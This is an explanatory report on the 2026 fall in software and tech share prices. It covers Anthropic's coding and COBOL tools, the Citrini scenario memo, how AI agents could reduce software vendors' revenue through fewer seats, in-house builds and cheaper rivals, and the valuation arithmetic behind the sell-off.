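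Claude Code Security checks a program's code before the program goes into use, but most of the companies whose shares fell do other kinds of work. CrowdStrike watches computers for signs of a break-in, and Okta controls who can log in. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, names Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck as the companies with the most to lose. These four were mostly privately held, so investors who wanted to act on the news had to sell shares in other companies.

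CSIS judged that the market had overreacted, and security shares rebounded within days. CSIS also attributes the further falls on Monday 23 February to Anthropic's tool. CrowdStrike and Zscaler lost around 11% that day, but so much else happened that Friday's losses are a better guide to the tool's effect.

IBM's shares fell 13.2% on the Monday after Anthropic published a blog post about COBOL, an old programming language. It was their biggest one-day drop since October 2000, according to *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (Thomas, 2026). Banks, insurers and governments still run COBOL programs on IBM's mainframes, which are large computers built for heavy, constant use. The programmers who wrote them have mostly retired and the documentation is often out of date, so customers have kept the old programs partly because it is expensive to work out what they do. If AI makes that cheap,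 customers can rewrite the programs in a modern language and run them on another company's computers.

In Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), Claude Code first reads all of a customer's code and maps which parts depend on each other, including links that exist only because two programs use the same file. It then translates one part at a time into a language such as Java and helps set up the old and new versions to run side by side. Tests check that both give identical results. The customer's engineers decide which parts to move first and whether the tests are good enough. Anthropic claimed the work would take "quarters instead of years".

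The post described a use for a tool that Anthropic already sold. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline 'cost-prohibitive' COBOL modernization* reported IBM's reply that moving code could not replicate decades of work integrating its hardware and software. That is a good reason for a bank to be cautious, but it doesn't answer Anthropic's point about cost.

The blog post cannot explain all of IBM's losses that month. The shares were down 27% in February, including Monday's fall, according to *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026), so they must have lost about 16% before Anthropic published the post.

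### The Citrini report

Investors also spent that Monday discussing *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. The small research firm Citrini had written it with Alap Shah and published it the day before.

In Citrini's scenario, companies start to replace office workers with AI agents in early 2026. Profits and share prices rise, and companies spend the extra money on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. GDP keeps growing, but little of the money reaches households, which Citrini called "Ghost GDP". Former professionals take worse-paid jobs, spend less and begin to default on mortgages that banks had considered safe. Customers of software companies use coding agents to build their own programs and cancel their subscriptions, so the software companies default on loans from private funds. By June 2028, unemployment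 is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

Citrini also described how agents would reduce middlemen's profits, with the food delivery company DoorDash as its main example. Coding agents would make delivery apps so cheap to build that dozens of rivals would appear, offering drivers 90% to 95% of the delivery fee. Drivers would follow twenty or thirty apps on one screen and have no reason to stay with DoorDash, whose profit margin would shrink to almost nothing.

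On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.7%. The companies in Citrini's story fell much more. American Express lost 7.2% and Capital One 8.8%, as investors worried that well-paid cardholders would spend less, according to *Stock Market Update*, a daily report from the financial site Briefing.com. DoorDash and KKR, an investment firm active in private lending, also fell sharply.

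Tariffs were another possible cause besides Citrini. President Trump had announced new tariffs of 10% on Friday and raised them to 15% on Saturday, and CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) attributed the fall to both tariffs and AI. But tariffs would normally hurt retailers, which import much of what they sell, and TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* listed retailers among the day's safe havens. Tariffs may explain part of the fall in the index, but they don't explain well why card companies fell seven or eight times as far.

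Most economists who replied thought the scenario made little sense for the economy as a whole. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agreed that people who lose their jobs or investments to AI will spend less. But if AI makes production cheaper, prices fall and everyone else can afford more. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a recession. Krugman allowed for one exception, in which the losers owe so much that they cut their spending by more than the winners raise theirs. He saw no evidence for it, but it is close to Citrini's scenario, which depends on defaults on mortgages and company loans. The disagreement is largely about how much debt the losers would have.

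The trading firm Citadel Securities replied in *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier. It added that daily use of AI at work was holding steady, when it should have been rising if AI were about to replace many workers. The firm expected limited computing power to hold back automation, because companies will keep human staff wherever AI costs more. It also argued that output cannot grow while total demand collapses, since somebody has to buy what the economy produces. That is correct as accounting, but the buyers need not be households. Companies could be buying data centres while their former employees fall behind on their mortgages, which is roughly what Citrini had imagined.

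There is some historical support for Citrini's memo. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, cites the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Workers can evidently wait a long time for their share of new wealth, but stagnant wages are much milder than the crash in the memo, which Citrini itself called a thought experiment. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reported that the economics blogger Noah Smith called the memo a "scary bedtime story".

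Krugman was sure that Citrini was wrong about the wider economy but accepted that it might be right about how badly AI would disrupt particular businesses, so his view offered little comfort to DoorDash's shareholders.

### What investors bought instead

On 12 February, the day freight shares collapsed, the S&P 500 lost 1.6%. Equinix, which runs data centres, rose 10.4% because its forecasts for 2026 beat analysts' expectations, even though its quarterly results had disappointed them. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reported that Walmart gained 3.8% and McDonald's 2.7%. On 23 February, makers of food and household goods rose 1.5% as a group, and healthcare companies rose 1.2%. Investors were moving money into companies that supply AI developers or sell products AI can't easily replace.

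Chipmakers' shares moved in both directions. Nvidia was down 3.6% at one point on 3 February, when nearly all large technology companies were falling. But South Korea's main share index rose 3.1% on 12 February, a week after the country's software companies had fallen sharply, largely because of gains by the memory chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix. Demand from AI data centres had pushed up the price of memory. Cisco, which buys memory for its networking equipment, fell 12.3% in New York the same day after warning that its profit margin might shrink.

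## How could an AI agent take revenue from a software company?

An agent can cost a software company revenue in five ways. Customers may need fewer seats because fewer people do the work. They may use coding agents to write their own version of the program. An agent may do the job without the program. People may work through the agent instead of the program's own screens, leaving the vendor with a database it can't charge much for. And because software now costs less to write, new companies may enter the market at lower prices. A vendor may be exposed to some of these and not others. A payroll program is hard to replace, for example, but a vendor that charges by the employee still earns less when its customers employ fewer people.

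### Fewer people, fewer seats

The customer in the earlier example pays $1.2 million a year for 1,000 seats, or $1,200 each. If agents take over some of the work and 150 people leave, the customer drops their seats at the next renewal. The vendor then loses $180,000 a year, or 15% of its revenue from this customer, even though the customer hasn't switched to a rival and everyone who remains still uses the program. To recover that revenue, the vendor could raise the price of the remaining 850 seats by about 18%, to about $1,412 each, or keep the seat price the same and charge $180,000 a year for the agents' use of the program.

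Some people in the industry expect much larger cuts. One of them told the trade site VKTR that a deal for 50 users had become a deal for three. The vendor would have to raise its seat price almost seventeenfold to make up for that, so it would need another way to charge. The consultancy BCG's *Rethinking B2B Software Pricing in the Era of AI* reports that 40% of the IT buyers BCG surveyed named cutting seats as their main way to lower software spending.

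But the customer in the example can easily afford the higher price. If each of the 150 employees cost $80,000 a year, the customer saves $12 million on payroll, and the vendor is asking for 1.5% of that. The remaining users may also get more out of the program than before. Bain's *Per Seat Software Pricing Isn’t Dead, but New Models Are Gaining Steam* makes this point about AI features, which can make each seat more valuable even if the number of seats stays the same.

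Whether the vendor gets its 18% depends on the customer's alternatives. A customer with no good alternative will probably pay. One that could build a replacement or buy from a cheaper rival will use that to bargain. Losing seats therefore hurts the vendor most when one of the other threats is also credible.

The losses also depend on who uses the seats. MGI Research's *How to Pressure-Test the Seat-based SaaS Business Model* considers seats safer if they belong to people who make decisions, such as a finance chief with a planning tool or a lawyer reviewing a contract. That is true of the finance chief, since a company has only one, but it is less convincing for lawyers, because a legal department may need fewer of them if it reviews contracts twice as fast.

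### Customers write their own software

A customer might also cancel all 1,000 seats and have coding agents write a replacement. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) examines when that would make sense. It starts from the old economic idea that a company does a job itself when dealing with an outside supplier would cost more than organising the work internally. Standard products are usually cheaper to buy. The more a product has to fit one company's particular needs, the more that company depends on a single supplier, and the stronger the case for making it in-house.

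Klotz then asks how agents change seven considerations: cost, competitive advantage, customisation, dependence on a vendor, speed, quality and legal compliance, and the company's own skills. Agents strengthen the case for building software when it has to fit the company closely or could give it an edge over competitors. Compliance is still a strong reason to buy. A company without people who can direct agents and check their code can't sensibly build anything, however little the code costs.

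Building its own software would make a company only moderately less dependent on vendors. The company would own its code but depend on an AI supplier that sets the price of every later change and can see how the business works. Klotz thinks the company would be less tied to the AI supplier than to a software vendor, because several suppliers offer similar models and the company can take its code elsewhere.

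| Type of software | Examples | Klotz's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple internal tools | Reports, basic workflows | Build by default |
| Programs that set a company apart | Customer-facing features, the company's own analytics | Consider building first |
| Standard programs under heavy regulation | Health records, financial reporting | Buy from a certified vendor |
| Critical systems of record | Core banking, main finance and supply chain systems | Buy, and build only extensions |

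Upkeep is the weak point in the case for building. Klotz divides the cost of a program into the cost of writing it and the cost of running, fixing and changing it afterwards. By a common rule of thumb, 60% to 80% of the total comes after launch.

Suppose our customer could replace its program for $10 million over five years, with $3 million to write the new one and $7 million to maintain it. The subscription costs $6 million over the same period, so the customer subscribes. If agents cut the writing cost by 80%, the total falls to $7.6 million. The subscription is still cheaper, and would be even if the code were free, because maintenance alone costs $7 million. With the 80% cut, building breaks even only if agents also reduce the maintenance cost by about 23%.

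Klotz expects agents to make some maintenance cheaper, such as fixing routine bugs, but also lists new costs: fees for the AI models, checks on the code the agents write, and connecting the new program to the old ones. The rule of thumb for maintenance costs is based on books published between 1980 and 2002, when people did all the maintenance, so it is a poor guide to what agents will cost.

There is some direct evidence that maintaining software is harder for agents than writing it. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) cites EvoClaw, a test in which agents make a long series of changes to the same program. Agents that scored above 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% on this continuous work, because small errors in early changes spread into later ones and the agents rarely recovered. The continuous score is more relevant to business software, which companies keep changing for years.

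*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build such systems. Agents had to build and launch 30 kinds of business software without help, working from specifications that averaged 4,363 lines. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 20.68%. Most attempts failed long before the agent reached the difficult business rules. In a sample of 480 parts from two agents' work, 63.5% failed because the system never ran stably, and another 32.1% because it opened but was badly incomplete.

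These scores understate what a company could do. An engineer who saw that the database wouldn't start could fix it and let the agent carry on. The engineer would also be unlikely to stop after half an hour, the average time Opus 4.7 took in one version of the test. The tested models are also out of date, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, a month after the paper came out. The kinds of failure will probably change more slowly than the scores. Agents did worst on finance, commerce and collaboration software, where many users change the same records, and even the best agent scored under 12% on access control, the rules for who may see and do what.

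Security and liability are further reasons for customers to buy software rather than build it. Klotz cites a 2024 study in which more than 62% of programs written by language models had weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Newer models may write safer code, but somebody still has to look for weaknesses and fix them quickly, which a vendor does once for thousands of customers. If a program that a company built itself miscalculates wages or leaks medical records, that company bears the consequences, because suppliers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for what their tools write. Vendors that serve regulated industries have also spent years collecting the certificates and audit documents that banks and hospitals need.

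Klotz reasoned from theory and did not test the model on real companies. The weight of each consideration is a matter of judgement, the regulations are European, and the estimate of what agents can do dates from early 2026. The model also leaves out free open-source programs, which an agent could adapt instead of starting from scratch. Still, it leads to a useful prediction: companies will keep the core of a vendor's system and replace the pieces around it. That could hurt vendors even if few customers leave, because vendors rely on selling extra products to existing customers. If our customer keeps its 1,000 seats but builds its own version of a $200 add-on, the vendor loses a sixth of its revenue from that customer.

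### The agent does the job itself

Cao goes further and argues that many tasks won't need a finished program at all. Programmers write the rules of ordinary software before anyone uses it. An agent works out what to do when asked, writes and runs whatever code it needs, and then discards the code. The user describes the result they want and checks it afterwards. Anthropic's legal plugin works roughly like this, so a legal department that uses it may never buy contract-review software.

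This suits work that differs every time, such as researching a supplier or drafting a reply, but it suits payroll badly. If an agent works out the wages of 5,000 employees afresh each month and gets 99.9% of them right, five people get the wrong pay, and it may be a different five the next month. An auditor will want to know which rule produced each figure, and the company can't easily show this if the agent has thrown its code away. The company also pays model fees for every run, while a fixed program does the same calculation for almost nothing.

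The obvious remedy is to keep the code once it works, but the company then has its own program to maintain.

Products that help people organise and automate office tasks are therefore more exposed than those that keep the official figures. Avalos, Cornelli and Eren reach a similar view in *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), written for the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks. They think AI can most directly replace productivity and automation tools.

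### The agent becomes the screen

A vendor may end up in a weaker position even if it keeps the customer, the customer's records and every seat. For example, a salesperson who used to open Salesforce in the morning might now ask Claude which customers to call. Claude looks up the answer in Salesforce and enters the notes after each call, so the salesperson may not see a Salesforce screen all week.

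Salesforce then has fewer chances to show that person a new product. It also loses some of the protection it gets from people being used to its software. If staff only talk to Claude, they may not notice which company's database it uses. Their employer can switch vendors without retraining anyone, so Salesforce has to compete on the price of storage and record-keeping.

A system of record does more than store data, however. It checks that an invoice matches an order, logs who changed a price, and lets managers see only their own team's salaries. An agent has to respect those permissions. If a company copies its personnel data into a folder so that an agent can work faster, it has to rebuild these rules or accept that anyone who asks the agent may learn what the chief executive earns. Most companies would rather have the agent go through the original system, and then the vendor can charge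 for access, limit it, or offer its own agent that works better with the data.

A vendor that charges heavily for agents' access gives customers a reason to move their records elsewhere, though its position is strong as long as moving stays expensive. Agents may help with the move, but how much is disputed. Klotz lists moving data and rules out of old systems among the tasks agents do badly, because much of what those systems do was never written down. In the blog post about COBOL that sent IBM's shares down sharply in February, Anthropic claimed that Claude Code can speed up this work.

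### Cheaper rivals

New competitors can reduce a vendor's revenue without winning any of its customers. If a start-up offers a similar program for $700 a seat, our customer can show the quote to its current vendor and ask for a discount. A 10% discount costs the vendor $120,000 a year. Avalos and colleagues expect established companies to add AI to their products and keep their customers in many cases, but at thinner profit margins.

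Even with the code written, a new company still has to find customers, persuade them to trust it with their data, connect to the programs they already use and support them when something breaks. Established vendors can also use the same coding agents. Klotz expects them to spend the savings on more features instead of cutting prices, which would leave a newcomer trying to catch up with a product that improves as quickly as its own.

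Anthropic is a more serious rival than most start-ups because it already has the customers and owns the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Information, which counted 13 Anthropic tools for particular industries or kinds of work, including finance, law and small businesses. Some of these tools compete with companies that build products on Claude. Anthropic used to warn those companies before launching a competing product but no longer always does.

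The companies reply that they know their industries better, meet those industries' requirements for monitoring AI systems, and let customers choose between models. Anthropic can hire people who know an industry, but it has less reason to sell its competitors' models, so the choice of models may be the hardest advantage to copy.

### Would people do their taxes with Claude?

Intuit is a good test of these arguments because investors sold its shares early and heavily. Colvin (2026), in *Intuit was an AI pioneer. Why its stock became a SaaSpocalypse casualty*, describes it as the worst performer in the S&P 500 at the start of the year. Its main products are TurboTax, which Americans use to file their tax returns, and QuickBooks, an accounting program for small businesses. Investors feared that people would stop using TurboTax and instead give their tax forms to a general AI model and ask for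 a finished return. Losing seats is not much of a danger for TurboTax, since people have to file a return whether or not their employer uses agents.

Intuit's defenders answer that taxes are too complicated, and mistakes too costly, for that. Intuit argues in a statement on its AI partnerships that financial decisions demand more accuracy than most uses of technology, and that it therefore controls the customer's experience and offers help from human experts. Money (2026) reported in February that experts considered it risky to have AI do your taxes, and probably unnecessary. (The magazine's sources included the TurboTax vice president in charge of AI products, and it may earn fees from its partners.)

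The argument about risk is better than the one about complexity. Tax rules are published and most questions about them have a right answer, so preparing a return suits AI better than much other office work does. Someone with one employer and no investments doesn't have a complicated return. But the taxpayer is responsible for a wrong return, and a chatbot's developer won't pay the penalty. Intuit's chief executive, Sasan Goodarzi, told Colvin, "People don't buy software. They buy confidence." TurboTax promises its customers the largest refund they are due and can put them in touch with an accountant.

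Goodarzi also said that people spend seven times as much on tax and accounting experts as on the software. Intuit now sells both, and it could win some of that larger market if AI lets each of its experts serve more customers. But independent accountants can use AI in the same way.

Intuit is less secure if customers use its services through agents instead of its own interface. Goodarzi said "the big question" is who will own the "customer interaction layer". Intuit already depends on Anthropic. TurboTax has used Claude to write explanations of people's taxes since at least the 2024 filing season, according to Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers*. TurboTax also offers its services inside Claude and ChatGPT. Insightful Accountant's *Intuit Partners with Anthropic to Bring Custom AI Agents to Consumers* explains that users can connect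 their data to Claude, estimate a refund with Intuit's tools and book an appointment with a TurboTax expert.

Goodarzi said the contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic state that "we own the customer experience and the customer relationship". That protects Intuit once someone has chosen TurboTax, but it doesn't make people choose TurboTax when they ask Claude about taxes, and it lasts only as long as the contracts do. In November Goodarzi described AI tools as "new front doors for discovery", according to PYMNTS's *Intuit CEO Says AI Tools Are New Front Doors for Discovery* (2026). Intuit benefits if these tools bring in new customers, but it doesn't own the tools.

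Intuit's results fit this division fairly well. In August it reported that sales of QuickBooks Online Accounting had grown 20%, while the number of TurboTax units had fallen 2% (24/7 Wall St., *Intuit Q4 2026*, 2026). Its shares still fell 12% because of a cautious forecast, which made investors worry about QuickBooks as well (Moadel, *Intuit Sinks 12% as AI Disruption Fears Spread From TurboTax to QuickBooks*, 2026).

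24/7 Wall St.'s *Intuit Q1 2027* (2026) reported that in November the division that includes QuickBooks was still growing at 15%, but Intuit lowered its forecasts for its consumer business and for Credit Karma, a service that recommends loans and credit cards. Credit Karma needs people to come to it when they want a loan, and they could ask an AI model instead, whereas QuickBooks holds a company's accounts, which are awkward to move.

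This is only suggestive, because weaker lending or a cheaper competitor could also explain the lower forecasts. Part of QuickBooks' growth also comes from higher prices. Intuit has been able to raise prices so far, as the vendor in the seat example needs to do, but it can't make up for lost customers that way indefinitely.

### Charging by use or by result

A vendor that expects to lose seats can instead charge by use, such as for each document an agent processes, or by result, such as for each problem the agent solves. AI gives it another reason to do so, because every request costs money to answer and a heavy user of AI features can cost more than their subscription brings in. Nucleus Research's *How AI economics reshape software pricing models* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, where customers pay for seats that hardly anyone uses.

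*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the prices that AI companies and cloud providers published in September. Gupta works at Stripe, which sells billing software, and left Stripe out of the sample. Of the 29 products from leading AI companies with public prices, 16 were subscriptions with a limit on use, seven charged purely by use, and only one charged by result. Established software companies mostly kept charging per seat and added other charges on top. GitHub, for instance, charges per seat for its coding assistant, includes a monthly allowance of its more expensive requests, and bills for any beyond that.

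Charging by use protects the vendor from the cost of heavy users and saves light users money. It also makes budgets harder to plan, so many vendors sell credits, which customers buy or receive in advance. Credits cap the bill, but they also let the vendor raise its price without changing the published price of a credit. If a report that used to take five credits now takes six, the customer pays 20% more for it. The vendor can also keep the savings if its own AI costs fall.

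Charging by result moves the risk to the vendor, which earns nothing when its agent fails. Both sides have to agree on what counts as a result and who caused it. Gupta found such prices only in customer service, where it is fairly easy to see whether a problem has been solved. Intercom charges $0.99 for each question its agent Fin resolves, with a minimum of 50 resolved questions a month. Even in customer service, a customer who gives up in frustration can look much like a satisfied one. Other results are harder to price. PYMNTS's *AI Pushes SaaS Toward Usage-Based Pricing* mentions contracts tied to faster loan approvals or higher online sales, but sales also depend on the product, the season and the competition.

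At Intercom's price, the vendor in the seat example would need about 182,000 resolved questions a year to replace the $180,000 it lost. That is about 1,200 for each of the 150 people who left, or five per working day, and a support worker would normally answer more than that. *The Digital Payroll* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, gives a hypothetical example in which an automated workflow costing $10,000 a year replaces a $1,200 seat. At that price, the vendor would need to sell only 18 workflows. Activant has reason to be optimistic because it invests in such companies, but the arithmetic is plausible because customers would compare the vendor's price with salaries instead of the price of other software.

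The vendor only gets this money if the customer uses its agent. If the customer uses Cowork, Anthropic gets paid for the work, and the vendor can again charge only for access to its records. Even when the customer uses the vendor's agent, the vendor keeps less of each dollar than it did from seats, because it has to pay for the model. If the model costs 50 cents per question, the vendor keeps about $89,000 from 182,000 questions before other costs.

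Pricing by result therefore suits a start-up better than an established vendor. A start-up's revenue grows as its agent resolves more questions, but an established vendor also loses revenue from the seats it already sells, because its customers need fewer support staff.

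## Was such a large fall in price reasonable?

Investors marked down software shares within weeks, although vendors would lose seat revenue gradually, as contracts came up for renewal. Analysts were meanwhile raising their forecasts of 2026 profit growth for software companies in the S&P 500, from 17% at the end of 2025 to 21%, according to a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished on 11 March. Most of a share's price comes from profits much further away than 2026, so the selling could still have been reasonable, though many commentators concluded that it made no sense.

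### How a small change in growth moves a price

A share entitles its owner to part of the cash a company will produce for as long as the company lasts. Buyers pay less for cash that arrives later, since they could earn a return on their money in the meantime. An investor who requires a 9% annual return would pay $100 today for $109 in a year.

Suppose a company produces cash C a year, growing forever at a rate g, and investors require a return r. If g is smaller than r, the company is worth C/(r - g). At r = 9% and g = 4%, that is 20 times C. If the cash comes in steadily through the year, about 5% of the value comes from the first year, 22% from the first five years, and 61% from the years after the tenth.

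If investors now expect growth of 2%, the value drops to C divided by 0.07, or 14.3 times C. The company has lost 29% of its value, though this year's profit is unchanged. A year later, its cash would be about 2% below the old forecast, a gap that could easily be mistaken for normal quarterly variation. Almost nine tenths of the lost value comes from lower expected cash after year ten.

Fear of a sudden collapse has the same effect. Suppose the cash keeps growing at 4%, but each year there is a risk h that the company loses its whole business. Shareholders get the cash only if the company survives, so their expected cash grows at g - h instead of g, and the value is C/(r + h - g). With h = 2%, the value is again 14.3 times C. The chance of losing the business within ten years is only about 18%, so even if an investor who sold for this reason was right about the risk, the company would most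 likely have a decade of good results afterwards.

| What investors expect | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 4% | 20 times C | |
| Growth of 3% | 16.7 times C | -17% |
| Growth of 2% | 14.3 times C | -29% |
| Growth of 4%, with a 2% yearly risk of losing the business | 14.3 times C | -29% |
| Growth of 4% for five years, then 2% | 15.5 times C | -22% |

The formula shows how little investors had to change their minds to produce a fall like the US software index's 26%. It can't give the right price for Salesforce, because no company grows at one rate forever and reported profit isn't the same as cash.

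Good current earnings are therefore weak evidence against the fear. Deutsche Bank strategists wrote in March that they had "not come across a single software company" expecting AI to reduce its revenue in 2026, but that year accounts for only a twentieth of the value in the example. Analysts usually forecast three to five years ahead, and Reuters reported in February that some of them blamed the selling on doubts about the years after that. Those later years account for 78% to 86% of the value in the example. Salesforce had beaten profit forecasts seven quarters in a row by December, Jadeja noted, and its shares still fell about 10% because its own forecast was cautious.

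Investors can learn something from results about how quickly a slowdown is coming. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, told Jose in October that the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. But even if the slowdown to 2% growth comes five years late, the company is still worth 22% less than before.

Prices can recover just as easily. If investors go back to expecting 4%, the value rises from 14.3 to 20 times C, a gain of 40% with no change in profit. The US software index gained about 41% between 9 April and 6 October. Profit forecasts also rose, but far too little to explain that gain. According to Jose, expected profit growth for 2026 rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, which makes expected profit only about 6% larger.

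### Huang and Murphy: AI won't replace everything

At a conference in San Francisco on 3 February, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software tools "the most illogical thing in the world", according to remarks TechCentral published the next day. He argued that a person or robot with a job to do will pick up an existing tool instead of inventing a new one, and that the latest advances in AI are about using tools. He still thought the selling was overdone three weeks later, after Nvidia published its results, according to *Nvidia's Huang believes markets are wrong on software selloff* (Khan, 2026).

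Huang is probably right that agents will use existing programs, since Cowork's own plugins connect to them. But a software company can earn less from a program even if agents use it constantly, for instance because customers need fewer user licenses. Nvidia's chips run much of the world's AI, so Huang also had an interest in presenting AI as good for everybody.

Mark Murphy, who leads research on American business software at JPMorgan, told Reuters that it was "an illogical leap" to go from a personal productivity tool to every company writing and maintaining its own replacement for all its critical software. He was right about the plugins. They were mostly text files, and agents have done badly when researchers asked them to build whole business systems.

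But share prices didn't imply that every company would do this. On the assumptions above, 14.3 times C is a fair price for a company whose annual cash grows at 4% for another 25 years and then falls to zero. In a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) on 11 February, Mark Luschini, chief investment strategist at Janney Montgomery Scott, complained that people were acting as if software were "on a straight line to zero". Investors who expected that would have paid far less. Even Adobe, which makes Photoshop and became one of the cheapest large software companies, traded at just under 10 times expected profit in April. If all that profit were cash, this would be a fair price for a business that grew for about 14 more years and then closed.

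Two other defences of software shares have similar weaknesses. Michael Mullaney of Boston Partners said in the same article that "a mere deceleration in earnings" didn't justify such a fall, but a permanent deceleration can. Talley Leger of The Wealth Consulting Group asked Reuters whether better AI tools shouldn't make software cheaper to write and so raise profit margins. They should do so for a company whose competitors don't have the tools, but when everyone has them, competition is likely to push prices down as well.

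### Arya: investors can't have it both ways

Vivek Arya, who covers chipmakers for Bank of America, accused investors of contradicting themselves. In a note of 3 February, described in Lichtenberg's *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense* (2026), his team claimed that the selling depended on two scenarios. In one, spending on AI earns such poor returns that it can't keep growing. In the other, companies adopt AI so widely that established software becomes obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once", they wrote.

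Arya was mainly defending chipmakers, whose shares were falling along with software stocks. He compared the selling to that of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap AI model and investors briefly doubted that anyone would need so many chips.

Even if Arya's two outcomes can't both happen, investors can sensibly worry about both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI spending fails and chip shares halve, and a separate 20% chance that AI succeeds so well that software shares halve. Until investors know which outcome will happen, if either, both groups of shares should be 10% cheaper. Lichtenberg made a similar argument in reply to Arya, saying that investors reprice risk long before they know the outcome.

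AI could replace business software without earning much for the companies paying for data centres, because customers might keep most of the savings. Arya also assumed that these companies must do well if AI replaces software. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, says that AI that replaced business software at scale would bring them "extraordinary returns". But suppose an agent can do the same work as the software for which the customer pays $1.2 million a year for 1,000 seats. Several AI developers compete so hard for the job that the winner charges $200,000 and spends $190,000 on computing and other costs. The software vendor loses $1.2 million in revenue, and the customer saves $1 million. The AI developer makes only $10,000, a poor return on an expensive data centre.

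Something like this happened with the internet. Companies that had laid fibre-optic cable across continents went bankrupt in the early 2000s because they had built far more than they could sell. The cheap capacity helped websites take the classified advertising that newspapers depended on.

Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Jose that the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres might make AI coding a bigger threat. If companies build too many data centres, their owners will earn poor returns and computing will be cheap for anyone who wants to replace a software vendor, so Arya's two outcomes would have the same cause.

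There are some signs that competition is already passing savings on to customers. Candy and Harrison (2026) of JPMorgan show in *Sector spotlight* that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI developers usually charge, has fallen steeply since 2023. Customers have kept only part of the benefit, because harder tasks use many more tokens. But customers are paying Anthropic alone billions of dollars a quarter, however much of that it keeps after costs.

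Arya's argument does work against the selling of chip shares, which was an odd response to AI's threat to software. An undated J.P. Morgan commentary made the point in reverse, saying that a lasting loss of value in software would require somebody to keep buying the semiconductors, electricity and cooling that AI runs on. Chipmakers' shares later rose sharply, so Arya was right to defend them, but their rise doesn't show that software shares were too cheap.

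### The case for selling

Investors who defended the selling mostly made modest claims. James St. Aubin, chief investment officer at Ocean Park Asset Management, told Reuters on 4 February that software companies' advantages over their competitors looked "a lot more narrow". He said the fall might be an overreaction, "but the threat is real and valuations must account for that". The fall could be reasonable even if Cowork replaced no software. If its release persuaded investors that the yearly risk to a software company was 2%, not the zero they had assumed, they had a good reason to pay 29% less.

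The Swiss bank UBS based its argument on profit margins. Software companies' margins and analysts' forecasts of their revenue growth were both at their highest in at least 20 years of data. Investors were paying 26 times expected profit for the shares, down from 35 in 2025, which implied that they expected those estimates to fall. High margins also attract competitors. If a vendor's margin drops from 25% of revenue to 20%, its profit falls by a fifth, and so does its value if growth stays the same. If growth also slows from 4% to 3%, the vendor loses a third of its value, even if it is in no danger of bankruptcy.

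Others found the companies too hard to judge. Brad Conger, chief investment officer at Hirtle Callaghan, normally likes cheap shares but wasn't tempted in April. "The more time we spend on it, the more uncertain it is", he said in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. Such an investor may ask for a higher return, r, before buying. If r rises from 9% to 10%, the value falls by 17%, as much as it would if the growth rate fell by one percentage point.

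Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, argued on a results call on 2 February that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many SaaS companies risked becoming irrelevant. Palantir sells AI software, so this was partly a sales pitch. Fortune (2026) reported that SAP disputed Karp's claim. The same article quoted Ed Yardeni of Yardeni Research, who thought it was too soon to tell how useful Anthropic's tools would be but noted that investors had cut valuations anyway.

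Some of the evidence for selling was weaker than it looked. Prof G Media saw signs that software revenues were "already softening" because only 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts that season, compared with 85% for technology as a whole, which includes chipmakers. But the share among all S&P 500 companies was slightly lower than for software, at 66%, according to Bloomberg's article of 11 February.

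St. Aubin doesn't say how far prices should fall, which is the main weakness of the argument. A real threat could justify a loss of 10% or 50%, and since good results can't disprove the threat, investors can keep using the argument however far prices have fallen. Troy Rohrbaugh, who helps run JPMorgan's investment bank, said in March that people were in a "sell first, figure it out later mode" and that this would last a while, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan’s Rohrbaugh Says Stock Market’s in ‘Sell First’ Mode* (2026).

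Investors also sold shares in companies that AI was helping. Snowflake, which makes software for storing and analysing data, fell 27% in the six trading days to 5 February. It had just signed a $200 million partnership with OpenAI, and had signed a similar one with Anthropic in December. Critics of the selling have a much better case here. A two-point change in expectations is plausible for the average software company, but it's hard to see why shares in a supplier to AI developers should fall as much as those of a company whose customers might leave.

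Picking the winners was harder than the critics suggested. In February, JPMorgan strategists recommended a basket of "AI-resilient" companies that included Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Datadog and ServiceNow, according to The Star's *AI disruption fears create buying chance in US software stocks, strategists say* (2026). By autumn, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike had at least doubled for the year, while ServiceNow had lost more than 40%.

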